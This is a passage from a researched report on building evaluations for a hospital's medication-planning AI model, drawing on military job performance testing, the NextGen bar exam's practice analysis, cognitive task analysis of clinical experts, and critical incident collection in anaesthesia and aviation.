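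Those two claims need separate evidence. In all 13 jobs, the entrance test predicted written job knowledge better than it predicted hands-on performance, as we would expect if some people are better at written tests. A vendor who defends an exam score by showing that it agrees with other multiple-choice benchmarks relies on the same kind of overlap between written tests.

The blueprint also affected the results. Among Marine riflemen, the relevant entrance score correlated at 0.51 with land navigation, 0.13 with live firing and 0.02 with throwing grenades. Live firing made up a quarter of the total score. If the Marine Corps had dropped live firing, as the other services did, the entrance test would probably have looked like a better predictor of a rifleman's performance. An evaluator can therefore make a proxy exam look more valid, even unintentionally, by choosing job tasks that resemble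 the exam.

### Project A and the dimensions of performance

Researchers in Project A, the Army's share of the research, collected about 270 measurements of each soldier and derived five dimensions of performance from them: core technical proficiency, general soldiering proficiency, effort and leadership, personal discipline, and physical fitness and military bearing.

Cognitive tests best predicted technical and general proficiency, and questionnaires about temperament and interests added little. For effort, discipline and fitness, those questionnaires improved on the entrance test and were sometimes the best predictors. A soldier's test scores could therefore be good evidence of the ability to repair a radio but poor evidence of reliable attendance.

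Part of this division may come from the way the Army measured the five dimensions. The two proficiency scores came from hands-on and written tests, while the other three dimensions came mainly from ratings and personnel records. Test scores tend to correlate with each other, whatever the subject. But what people can do does differ from what they usually do, and the hands-on tests could not measure that difference because soldiers knew an examiner was watching.

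The hospital therefore needs to separate two aspects of "performance" before anyone tries to predict it. One is whether the model can write a correct plan, and the other is whether it follows the hospital's rules over thousands of routine drafts. A test of medical knowledge may be little help in predicting the second.

### Practice analysis and the new bar exam

American licensing boards have legal as well as scientific reasons to study the job. Knapp and Knapp trace the legal pressure to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case that established the importance of showing that an employment test relates to the job. Federal hiring guidelines issued in 1978 require an employer who defends a test by its content to analyse observable work. These rules formally apply to employers, but courts' views of them also guide licensing boards. A 1984 case involving the city of Chicago showed that even a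 sound job analysis cannot justify a test unless someone can show the link between the two.

Three American research associations jointly publish the professional rules, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 1985 edition made job analysis the primary basis for a licensing exam's content and limited the exam to what was crucial to protecting the public. The *Standards* left the choice of method to professional judgement.

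The redesign of the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass, is a recent example of the whole process. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, began reviewing it in 2018. According to one observer quoted by IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, the people NCBE consulted questioned "whether the exam actually measures minimum competence at all".

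NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force* describes the practice analysis that followed in 2019. Researchers compiled 179 tasks from O*NET, earlier studies, job advertisements and other sources, and three focus groups of lawyers revised them. After a pilot with 82 people, 14,846 lawyers rated tasks. About a fifth had been licensed for three years or less, and the rest had worked with or supervised such lawyers and answered on their behalf. Each person received only part of the survey, to limit fatigue.

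NCBE considered a task for the exam if at least half of either group reported that new lawyers performed it. Of the 179 tasks, 133 met this threshold. Setting up and maintaining a client trust account, which holds clients' money, was among the ten least common tasks. A new lawyer who mishandles one could lose a client's savings, but the threshold was based only on how common a task was.

NCBE treated the threshold as a guide and looked at different kinds of practice before dropping any task. For example, only 35 percent of respondents reported that new lawyers drafted wills and similar documents, but the figure was 95 percent among those who specialised in wills and estates. NCBE saw this as a reason to keep the task. For weighting, however, it suggests multiplying a task's importance by the percentage of lawyers who perform it, so that tasks which matter greatly to a few people do not take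 up too much of the exam.

That is sensible for an exam that every new lawyer must take in a limited number of hours, whatever their field. It makes less sense for an AI system, because the vendor may sell one model to every kind of law firm, and that model would then perform all the rare tasks that human lawyers divide among themselves. A model can also take a much longer exam than a person can, although hiring experts to grade it is expensive.

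The new exam, NextGen, had its first sitting in July 2026. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people completed it and that 647 in Washington State could not because of a technical fault at the venue. The exam measures seven skills, including legal research, client counselling and negotiation. Fifty-two jurisdictions are due to adopt it by July 2028.

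The practice analysis has brought the exam's content closer to legal practice, but candidates still receive a single score between 500 and 750, with no section scores, according to The Bar Examiner (2026). Strong research may therefore make up for poor advice to clients. It is also too early to know whether NextGen scores predict safe practice better than the old exam's scores did.

### Problems with the ratings

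People tend to rate too much of their work as essential. NCBE asked about 36 skills and personal qualities, from reading comprehension to networking, and every one passed its threshold for relevance. The average importance was about 2.5 on a scale with a maximum of 3. An evaluator can't set weights from ratings like these. NCBE accepts that people can also inflate their ratings of knowledge because they want to present themselves well, and it planned to link each area of knowledge to important tasks before finalising the blueprint. Answers about frequency are less open to inflation because respondents could count how often they do a task. In the hospital, the evaluator could ask physicians to rank tasks by the harm that a bad draft would do, so that they couldn't call everything essential.

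Raters also disagree about which tasks are important. Several of the armed services found that their experts differed considerably, partly because each knew a local version of the job. The National Academies conclude that the essence of a job is "in some sense a negotiated essence". Averages over hundreds of people can agree closely even when the individuals do not. In the bar survey, the average ratings by new and experienced lawyers had a correlation across the tasks of 0.90 for importance and 0.97 for frequency. Yet drafting or negotiating business agreements was part of new lawyers' work for 92 percent of respondents in real estate law and 11 percent in criminal appeals. NCBE kept such differences visible by reporting results by type of practice, and a hospital could do the same by ward.

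Importance ratings are less stable than frequency ratings. NCBE compared the ratings of 23 tasks in its national survey with those of similar tasks in a California survey, after converting them to a common scale. The average gap was 0.26 points for frequency and 0.46 for importance. For client trust accounts, the frequency ratings were identical, but importance was 3.2 in the national survey and 4.3 in California. The conversion may explain part of the gap, because the national scale had fewer points. Still, an evaluator concerned with safety relies most on importance ratings, and should check how much the blueprint changes when they change.

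Some of these differences may arise because task statements are so short. "Interview client" could mean a routine call or a first meeting with someone in custody, so respondents have to imagine a case before they can rate the task. The armed services had the same problem, since a soldier performs one task under many conditions, and their hands-on tests used fixed peacetime conditions. One remedy is to write the circumstances into the statement. The National Academies give a template for electronics repair that specifies the diagnostic data, the product, the working conditions, the part to replace and the method of scoring. For the hospital, "adjust a dose" would become "adjust the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys whose latest blood test is missing". Adding this detail quickly lengthens the list, but it brings each entry much closer to a test case.

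The job that people describe may also differ from the one they do. On average, 52 percent of new lawyers said they performed a given task, while 66 percent of experienced lawyers said that new lawyers did. Some new lawyers may not have done the rarer tasks yet. But the more time had passed since experienced lawyers last worked with a new one, the more tasks they counted as part of the job, which suggests that they were filling gaps from memory or assumption. Knapp and Knapp advise boards to consider repeating a practice analysis at least every five years, and sooner where the work changes quickly.

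Direct observation helps, and Air Force analysts even performed parts of the jobs themselves. But some critical tasks are so rare that an observer may never see them. Others, such as tracing a complex fault in a machine, happen largely in the technician's mind, so even a careful observer would record the repair without learning how the technician found the fault.

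## Cognitive task analysis: finding the decisions experts leave unsaid

Cognitive task analysis tries to recover the judgments that experts leave out when they describe their own work. Skilled people, such as a technician explaining how they found a fault, give incomplete accounts even when they try to be thorough. Years of practice make parts of a skill automatic, and people find it hard to report what they do without thinking. If the hospital asked its best physicians to write down how they plan a patient's medicines, they would probably omit many of their judgments.

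### How much experts leave out

Medical papers often put the share of a task that experts leave unsaid at about 70 percent. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) says that experts may omit up to 70 percent of a task's components and decision steps. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) gives a similar figure for the decisions that experts leave out when they teach.

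Swaby and colleagues took their figure from *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). For that study, researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed three other surgeons in detail and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers omitted 51 percent of the actions on the list, 71 percent of the clinical knowledge and 73 percent of the decisions. The list contained only five decisions, so a typical teacher left out three or four.

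An earlier study at the same university had a similar result. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons described 43, 25 and 38 percent of the decisions on a list of 16. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible.

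These two studies cover six surgeons and two procedures. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, cite research in other fields that also found omissions, but two of them had worked on the colonoscopy study. The percentages also depend on the reference list. In the colonoscopy study, a single analyst compiled the list from interviews with the same three surgeons. A more persistent interviewer would have produced a longer list and so a higher rate of omission. The lists count every decision equally, whether or not leaving it out would hurt anyone.

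The hospital should therefore expect large omissions but not rely on a particular percentage. Interviewing recovers some of what is missing. In the cricothyrotomy study, the surgeons described 44 percent of the steps unprompted and 66 percent once an interviewer probed them, so each surgeon still left out about a third.

### The critical decision method

The best-known form of such an interview is the critical decision method, in which a person recalls a non-routine event and answers questions about the decisions they made during it. Swaby and colleagues reviewed 80 studies of how clinicians make decisions and found that 36 used this method.

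The interviewer first helps the physician choose an incident that the physician handled personally and in which experience made a difference. When people describe routine cases, they tend to say how the work is supposed to go.

The physician tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer turns it into a timeline and reads it back. The physician corrects the order of events and fills gaps. Together they mark the decision points, the moments when the physician changed their mind about what was happening or could reasonably have acted differently.

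The interviewer then returns to each decision point and asks what the physician saw or heard that mattered, what they were trying to achieve, which other actions they considered, and why they rejected them. Specific questions work better than general ones. In *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation*, a study of placing breathing tubes, Kunkes, Makled and colleagues (2022) asked experts how they could tell by sight or feel that the blade holding the airway open was in the right position, and which steps novices struggle with.

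In the last pass, the interviewer asks what the expert would have done if the patient had been younger or the test result had arrived an hour later, and what a first-year doctor would have missed. The answers show which cues the decision depended on.

Suppose a physician at the hospital recalls a patient who was taking a blood thinner that the kidneys clear from the body. The patient's last kidney test was normal, but the physician held back the next dose and ordered a new test, which showed that the kidneys were failing. One line of the resulting table might look like this.

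| Decision | Cues | Goal | Options considered | Likely novice error | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the next dose and repeat the kidney test | Last test three days old; vomiting since then; little urine overnight | Avoid a bleed without leaving the patient unprotected against clots | Give the usual dose; give a lower dose; wait for a new test | Seeing a normal result and not checking its date | A normal test from this morning; a recent clot in the lung |

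To turn this line into a test case, the evaluator copies the patient's record as it stood just before the decision. The record contains the old test result, a nurse's note about the vomiting and a urine chart. The model has to draft the day's medicines, and it fails if it continues the usual dose without asking for a new kidney test. The case can catch an error of omission that a multiple-choice exam would miss.

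The last column supplies further cases. In one, the kidney test was done the same morning and is normal, so the draft should continue the medicine. A model that asks for another test every time would pass the original case and fail this one. In another, the patient had a clot in the lung the week before. Stopping the blood thinner without replacing it would be dangerous, so the draft should propose a different one.

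The detailed task statement from the job analysis described a similar patient whose blood test was missing. In this incident the patient had a test, but it was out of date, which made the mistake easier to make. The interview also records where each cue appeared, so the evaluator knows to include the nurse's note and the urine chart in the case.

One incident can't show how often a problem occurs, which is a reason to collect many incidents and count the kinds of failure, as the critical incident technique does. Medical researchers have seldom used cognitive task analysis to study danger. Of the 80 studies that Swaby and colleagues reviewed, 64 examined routine events, 13 examined challenging ones and 3 examined rare events or anomalies. Only 4 aimed mainly to identify or reduce errors.

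### Results in training

In the best-known medical example, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method to interview experienced neonatal intensive care nurses about how they recognised the early signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in newborns. Zehnder and colleagues report that 36 percent of the cues the nurses used to correctly diagnose sepsis appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. These cues included poor muscle tone, swelling and a look the nurses called "sick eyes". Teachers later added them to textbooks and courses.

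The finding shows that experts can use knowledge that nobody has written down, which matters for a model that learned from text. It does not show how well each cue separates infected babies from healthy ones. Experts can be wrong about what they rely on. To check a cue like "sick eyes", researchers would have to record it in many babies before anyone knew which were infected.

The hospital's model works from the record, so even if it could interpret every cue, it would miss any that staff didn't record. A nurse may not write down that a baby's eyes look wrong, for example. A test made from old records would also lack this cue, so a good score would not reveal the gap. If interviews show that physicians often rely on something they see at the bedside, the hospital may need to change what staff record or avoid using the model for those cases.

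Surgery has the most trials. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 studies with 327 participants, and 10 of the studies were randomised trials. Most compared a course built from interviews with experts against conventional teaching. Among surgical trainees, the standardized mean difference was 1.36 for knowledge of the procedure and 2.06 for technique. If scores followed a bell curve, the average trainee on the interview-based course would know more than about 91 percent of the conventionally taught group and have better technique than about 98 percent.

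Effects of this size are rare in education, and each of the two estimates comes from only four small trials. Allowing for the margin of error, the effect ranges from 0.67 to 2.05 for knowledge and from 1.17 to 2.96 for technique. Two studies that tested technique in medical students found no significant benefit. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners may need some surgical experience before they can use an expert's decisions.

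Only one study assessed trainees on real patients, as they inserted central venous catheters (tubes placed in a large vein). The group taught from the analysis had no complications and the other group had two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other studies used simulators, models or written and spoken tests. Only one of the 12 earned full marks for showing that its assessment was valid. If teachers write both the course and the assessment from the same interviews, their students will have an advantage on the assessment that may not carry over to the operating room.

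Results from other subjects are also favourable. Zehnder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon, which found an average effect size of 0.87 for teaching based on cognitive task analysis. With an effect of this size, the average student taught this way would do better than about 81 percent of those taught in other ways.

These studies give an evaluator indirect evidence. Teaching the decisions recovered by the interviews improved trainees' technique, so those decisions are probably relevant to the work. But the studies don't show that including them makes a better test, because they did not compare how well tests separate people who will do the job well from those who won't.

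### Direct evidence on tests

In *Job Knowledge Test Design*, DuBois, Shalin and colleagues (1993) wanted a cheap written test that could stand in for expensive hands-on testing in the US Marine Corps. They chose to test land navigation, in which marines plan and follow a route with a map, a protractor and a compass.

They thought ordinary job knowledge tests did only moderately well because of how designers chose the content. Designers typically relied on importance ratings from a job analysis, which covered mostly textbook rules and facts. Earlier research had found that experts and novices gave the same ratings, which suggests that the ratings miss what experts know. *Implications of Cognitive Psychology for Measuring Job Performance* makes a related criticism, that most testing technology comes into use only after someone has written the questions.

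DuBois and colleagues filmed eight sessions of about three hours each, in which pairs of marines planned and then walked a route of roughly three miles. Most were experts, but the researchers also watched two novices and two people who had not navigated for a couple of years. They used flat forest in North Carolina and bare mountains in California because navigating them requires different knowledge. As the marines worked, the researchers asked questions such as "How do you know you are at the checkpoint?" They also asked instructors and veterans of recent operations about errors they had seen.

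They used this material to chart the different ways of achieving each goal, such as travelling towards the next point. For each method, they noted why it works, when and how to use it, how to tell that it has succeeded, and what a navigator has to recognise on the map or the ground. They also noted typical mistakes, which helped them write plausible wrong answers. In one question, a patrol leader enters a marsh and loses sight of the landmark he was steering by. One option is to hurry through, and another is to stop and pick a new landmark with the compass.

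The new test's content was quite different from that of six existing Army and Marine Corps tests, as these selected shares of the questions show.

| Content | Average of six existing tests | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a route | 2% | 17% |
| Moving along it | 1% | 13% |
| Choosing which procedure to use | 1% | 12% |
| Recognising patterns | 26% | 38% |
| Facts and labels | 22% | 6% |

The researchers gave the 100-question test to marines at a base in California and had usable data for 358 of them. Scores correlated at 0.58 with five hands-on tests of navigation skills. In nine Army jobs with conventionally designed knowledge tests, the average correlation with hands-on scores was 0.38.

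This comparison favours the new method, but it involves different people doing different work. When DuBois and colleagues corrected for unreliable scoring, the gap narrowed to 0.68 against 0.59. Their sample also ranged from recruits just out of basic training to platoon sergeants averaging more than 11 years of service, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. A correlation of 0.58 is within the range that older job knowledge tests had reached in the military's hands-on research.

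A fairer comparison uses only the 31 marines who took both the new test and the Marine Corps' own written test. Researchers and instructors had both sent these marines out to find stakes in the wilderness. The marines' combined results correlated at 0.48 with the new test and 0.08 with the Marine Corps' test.

The old test had only 15 questions, and shorter tests give less consistent scores. A 15-question version of the new test would have had a correlation of about 0.36, according to a standard formula for the effect of test length. Length therefore explains some of the gap but probably not all. Chance might explain the rest, because with 31 people the margin of error around the old test's correlation of 0.08 runs from about −0.28 to 0.42.

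The results for separate topics also only partly fit the theory behind the test. Among these 31 marines, scores on questions about movement, which the older tests mostly lacked, correlated at 0.51 with the outdoor results, but scores on questions about planning, which the older tests also lacked, correlated at −0.07. The researchers also built a complex scoring model that accounted for each marine's navigation strategy, but it predicted performance no better than counting correct answers.

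DuBois and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say firm conclusions require studies of whole jobs. Two years later, in *A Cognitively-Oriented Approach to Task Analysis and Test Development*, DuBois, Shalin and colleagues (1995) presented the method as practical for other test designers. Their study remains the closest thing to a direct trial of the idea, which it modestly supports.

One part of their design would be unsafe for the hospital to copy. They decided how many questions each topic should get by asking experts how well it separates good navigators from poor ones, because a task that everyone does well adds little to a correlation. If nearly every physician remembers to check for allergies, this rule would leave allergies out of the hospital's test, even though the model might not check for them.

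Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues (2015), in *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, say that medical researchers have used cognitive task analysis more often to design assessments than to design teaching. Zehnder and colleagues describe a rating scale for anaesthetists' teamwork and awareness on which different raters agree well, and a scale for bladder surgery with good reliability and correlations above 0.5 in a check of its validity. These results show that cognitive task analysis can lead to a sound test, but nobody compared the scales with alternatives built in the usual way, so we don't know whether designers would have made worse ones without it.

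### Cost and trustworthiness

Interviewing is slow. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing colonoscopy, and they cite an estimate that trained analysts need 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. At that rate, capturing 20 hours of expertise would take the hospital at least 600 hours. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a guide to building tests of surgical skill, allows three to six months for this stage.

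The results may serve more than one purpose, which reduces the work needed for each. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Develop Simulation-Based Training for Medical Tasks* (Cannon-Bowers, Bowers and colleagues) describes a version that produces training needs, scenarios and performance measures together. DuBois and colleagues saved time by not formally coding their recordings, and report that the cognitive methods did not need substantially more resources than ordinary test design.

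The hospital can also save money by choosing where to use the method. Riggle, McCrory and colleagues (2013) point out that many medical procedures follow a fixed and well-documented order, so an interview may uncover less. Brown and colleagues recommend cognitive task analysis for work with high uncertainty and competing goals. The hospital might therefore interview physicians about suspected bloodstream infections and rely on job analysis for most renewals of long-standing prescriptions.

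Sources disagree about how many experts to interview. Kunkes and colleagues put the ideal at three to five, because each new person adds less than the one before, while the surgical guide typically calls for more than 15. A few might be enough if experts' omissions were unrelated. If each expert described 66 percent of the steps after prompting, as in the cricothyrotomy study, three together would miss only roughly 4 percent. But their omissions are probably related, since similar training makes the same steps automatic for everyone.

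Interviewing a wider range of experts may help more than interviewing a larger number. Kunkes and colleagues interviewed two anaesthetists, two emergency physicians and two paramedics, and found that the difficulty of placing a breathing tube depended heavily on the setting. An anaesthetist usually has a well-positioned patient and the right equipment, whereas a paramedic may have to move the patient before starting. Zehnder and colleagues warn that knowledge from a specialist centre may not apply in a hospital with fewer resources, and that nurses and physicians may describe the same event differently. To evaluate the hospital's model, it would be worth interviewing nurses and pharmacists because they see the consequences of a bad plan.

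Few studies show that two analysts would draw the same conclusions from the same interviews. Sullivan and colleagues had only one analyst, which they list as a weakness. At Kunkes's laboratory, one doctoral student did most of the coding. Only 7 of the 12 surgical training studies reported how they had drawn out the experts' knowledge. The hospital could have two analysts separately prepare decision tables from the same few recordings. If the tables differ greatly, the tests built from them would too.

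Memory is a further source of error. DuBois and colleagues note that people readily describe their reasoning in ways that don't match how they actually work, especially away from the task. The researchers also admit that an interviewer's questions can bias the answers. A physician who now knows that the patient's kidneys were failing may sincerely remember more suspicion than they felt at the time.

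Asking people to think aloud while they work avoids some of this. Zupanc and colleagues had 20 specialists do so during real colonoscopies, and one explained that he knew his position in the bowel from the blue tinge of the liver showing through the wall. But people can't speak as fast as they think, and talking could be dangerous in an emergency. Physicians who plan medicines at a desk could think aloud safely. For past incidents, the hospital can check the physician's account against the electronic record, which shows when each result arrived and when the physician ordered the new test. If the order came after the patient had started to bleed, the urine chart probably did not prompt it.

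## Critical incident technique: collecting failures and near misses

The account of the blood thinner incident came from one physician, but the critical incident technique would give the hospital accounts from many people and a way to sort them. John Flanagan developed the technique during the Second World War by asking American combat veterans to describe specific occasions when someone's actions had helped or harmed a mission. Woolsey (1986), in *The Critical Incident Technique*, reports that Flanagan's lists of critical behaviours proved more useful for selecting and training pilots than the vague descriptions they replaced.

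### Flanagan's procedure

Flanagan's 1954 paper describes a method with five steps. The evaluator first states the aim of the activity in everyday words, because people will use that statement to decide which incidents to report. "Good prescribing" is too vague, so the hospital might say that a draft should be safe to approve for this patient today. Even a short statement can expose disagreement, since some physicians may be content with an incomplete draft that saves them typing.

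The second step is to specify what counts as an incident. *Critical Incidents* (Spencer-Oatey, 2013) reprints Flanagan's definition of an incident as an observable activity complete enough to support conclusions about the person who did it. Flanagan wanted only the most and least effective behaviour, because people identify extremes more accurately than average behaviour. The hospital could count any draft that staff changed because it might have hurt the patient, and any draft that led a physician to correct their own mistake. It would leave out drafts that staff changed only for wording.

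Next the evaluator collects the incidents, usually by interview. Reports should be first-hand and describe what happened, without opinions. Small differences in the wording of questions matter. Woolsey, who studied friendship, had to change "your best friend" to "a close friend" because some men said they had no best friend. If the hospital asks when the model made a mistake, staff will probably think of wrong drugs and wrong doses. Asking when they had to add something to a draft should bring out more omissions.

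In the fourth step, the evaluator groups similar incidents and names each group. Flanagan admitted that this is subjective, and Woolsey threw out her first set of categories. The intended use should guide the grouping. An evaluator who wants test cases could group incidents by the task and the cue the model missed, while a software team might group them by cause. To make extraction more consistent, Woolsey had three assistants separately extract incidents from the same interview until they all produced the same ones.

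Finally, the evaluator interprets the categories and reports them, choosing how general the headings should be and saying whom the results cover.

Flanagan measured a study's size by its number of incidents rather than people, and thought a study might need anywhere from 100 to 4,000. His rule is to keep a running count of new critical behaviours and stop when another 100 incidents add only two or three. An invented tally for the hospital shows how this works.

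| Incidents collected | New categories in this batch | Categories so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 24 | 24 |
| 101–200 | 9 | 33 |
| 201–300 | 5 | 38 |
| 301–400 | 2 | 40 |

The hospital could stop at 400 incidents. About 2 in every 100 further incidents would still be of a new kind, which is acceptable for describing a job but less so for finding rare dangers. A failure that makes up one in 500 incidents has a 45 percent chance of not appearing among the first 400. The number of kinds found also levels off sooner if the categories are broad or if everyone interviewed does the same job, since pharmacists may still have new incidents to report after physicians' stories start to repeat.

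### Pilot error and cockpit controls

Psychologists at Wright Field, an air base in Ohio, collected incidents in much the same way before Flanagan published his procedure. In 1947, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones used interviews and written reports to study 460 errors that pilots had made in operating aircraft controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). A companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers 270 errors in reading instruments. Its researchers asked people to describe an error in detail.

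Fitts and Jones concluded that "pilot error" was a poor explanation. Designers' assumptions about how pilots should work did not match how pilots actually worked.

On some wartime aircraft, the controls for the wheels and the wing flaps looked alike and sat close together, so a pilot could easily move the wrong one. Manufacturing constraints made it impossible to move them further apart on existing aircraft, according to UX Magazine, so the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis gave them different shapes that pilots could recognise by touch. This is the best-known remedy for such errors, and conventional aircraft still have such controls. Chapanis introduced it before Fitts and Jones collected their 460 accounts, so the accounts supported the idea of designing cockpits around pilots but did not lead to this remedy. The accounts also can't show what share of all flying errors involved the controls,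 because Fitts and Jones collected only control errors for that study.

Forty years later, researchers adapted the same questions to driving and to using computers. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) reports that the categories for control errors carried over fairly well, but those for misreading instruments did not. The hospital might therefore borrow categories for mistakes people make when using the software, such as approving a draft with the wrong patient's chart open. It would probably need to create its own categories for the ways a model misreads a record.

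The hospital could also repeat the mistake that Fitts and Jones corrected. If a physician approves a draft that silently restarts a drug, the safety office may record that the physician failed to check it. The better explanation may be that the screen didn't show what the model had changed.

### Anaesthesia mishaps

In the 1970s, Jeffrey Cooper, a bioengineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues adapted the method from the study of aviation accidents, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's history (APSF, 2010). *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978) reports 359 preventable incidents, collected in 47 interviews with staff and trainee anaesthetists at one teaching hospital and coded under 23 headings. The most frequent incident was a disconnection in the circuit that carries gas to the patient's lungs, followed by unintended changes in gas flow and mixed-up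 syringes. The incidents ranged in severity from a faulty instrument for viewing the throat to disconnections that killed the patient.

Human error played a part in 82 percent of the incidents, and outright equipment failure accounted for 14 percent. The first figure is easy to misread because Cooper and his colleagues counted an incident only if the anaesthetist had clearly departed from accepted practice or the equipment had stopped working normally, which excluded most other causes. They also blamed equipment design in many of the categories of human error. Inexperience, poor communication, haste and distraction were other common factors.

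Preliminary results from a second hospital were similar, with one striking exception. When one anaesthetist relieved another there, the handover caused as many incidents as it uncovered. An evaluator who relies on incidents from another hospital could miss a local problem like this. *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) later extended the work to 139 people and more than 1,000 incidents.

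#### From incidents to monitoring standards

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3 percent of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12 percent of malpractice payouts. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) describes how this led the hospitals to set up a committee, which Eichhorn chaired. The committee examined past claims and incidents and judged that closer monitoring would prevent many accidents. Cooper co-authored the standards that followed.

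Those standards required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously, according to the summary of Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987) in *From the Literature*. They also required an oxygen analyser on every machine and an alarm for breathing-circuit disconnections, the most frequent incident in Cooper's interviews. In October 1986, the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards nationally.

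Cooper's research was therefore one source of the standards, but lawsuits were at least as important. Eichhorn also mentions a 1982 television programme about anaesthesia disasters and deaths in which a breathing tube went into the patient's gullet.

#### Whether deaths fell because of it

Anaesthesia has become much safer, but little of the improvement can be confidently credited to incident collection. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. Deaths due solely to anaesthesia fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 per million in the 1970s and 1980s, and 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. Most of the fall came between the first two periods, and more than half of the second period had passed before the standards existed. Bainbridge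 and colleagues say that the improvement began before the main safety efforts. Better drugs, training and equipment could all have contributed, but the studies lacked the detail to separate their effects.

Even the size of the fall in anaesthesia deaths is uncertain. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, found too little evidence for the decline that others had reported, largely because researchers used different definitions of an anaesthesia death. Published rates ranged from 1 in 1,388 anaesthetics to 1 in 85,708. In two hospital networks where Lagasse's colleagues reviewed every death around the time of surgery, an anaesthetist's error contributed to about 1 death per 13,000 anaesthetics.

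Eichhorn has more direct evidence for the standards. He reviewed severe accidents among about a million fairly healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals and judged that the new monitoring would have prevented most of those that happened before the standards. After the standards were adopted, such accidents fell more than fivefold. Malpractice premiums for the anaesthesia faculty fell by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991. But he was assessing his own committee's work, and no one ran a controlled trial, which he says would have been unethical and required enormous numbers of patients.

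Researchers have run trials of one device, the pulse oximeter, which clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood. The American standards encouraged its use in 1986 and required it from 1989. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) found no evidence that it changes patients' outcomes. Deaths are so rare that even large trials could miss a real benefit, and the standards covered much more than this device. The standards probably prevented some severe accidents, and the interviews probably helped the committee choose what to guard against, but nobody knows how many lives that saved.

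### Memory, blame and the missing denominator

In the talk *Critical Incidents, Anesthesia Safety And Record Keeping*, Cooper (2000) said that much was missing from the reports he collected in the 1970s because memory is "incomplete and often inaccurate". Flanagan had suggested treating a report as accurate if its details were full and precise, but a precise report can still be wrong. Cooper wanted operating rooms to record events automatically, as aircraft do. The hospital's software can already store each draft, the physician's edits and when each was made.

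Even with stored records, hindsight can make a reasonable draft look careless once reviewers know the patient bled. The hospital can reduce this bias by having reviewers judge the draft before they learn the outcome. A structured review may also help. Lagasse cites a study of one such system in which reviewers were no more likely to find human error when the outcome was severe.

People also have reasons not to report incidents. A physician who approved a dangerous draft may fear discipline, and one who caught such a draft may see no point in filling in a form. Reports of near misses, in which someone catches a failure or luck prevents harm, are valuable because they show which safeguards work.

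The technique's most serious weakness for evaluating deployment risk is that incident reports don't show how many times the model attempted the task. The number of reports can mislead because it depends on how often the task comes up, how often the model fails at it, and what share of the failures staff notice and report.

| | Wrong dose | Missing follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 30 | 6 |
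| Share of failures that staff notice and report | 50% | 10% |
| Actual failures | 60 | 60 |
| Drafts in which this failure could occur | 10,000 | 300 |
| Failure rate | 0.6% | 20% |

The model fails far more often at ordering follow-up tests than at doses, but follow-up tests come up in fewer drafts and are easy to overlook when missing. If the hospital relied on reports alone, it would worry five times as much about doses. It would normally know only the first row, but with good records it could also count the drafts in the fourth row.

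Cooper and his colleagues said their interviews had recovered an unknown fraction of the incidents people had experienced, so they could discuss only relative frequencies. Even relative frequencies are reliable only if people remember and report every kind of incident equally well. The hospital can use incident reports to decide what to test for, but it has to get the failure rate from the tests or from a count of drafts in use.

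### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has reduced the fear of reporting by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their accounts to NASA, which has no power to discipline them and removes identifying details before sharing anything. The FAA also generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, which gives people a reason to report while their memory is fresh. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (Barach and Small, 2000) examines near-miss systems outside medicine for lessons that hospitals could use.

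The hospital could copy the arrangement by having its pharmacy safety team receive the reports, with a promise that managers won't see who approved the draft. The promise would need limits, since few hospitals would agree to ignore recklessness.

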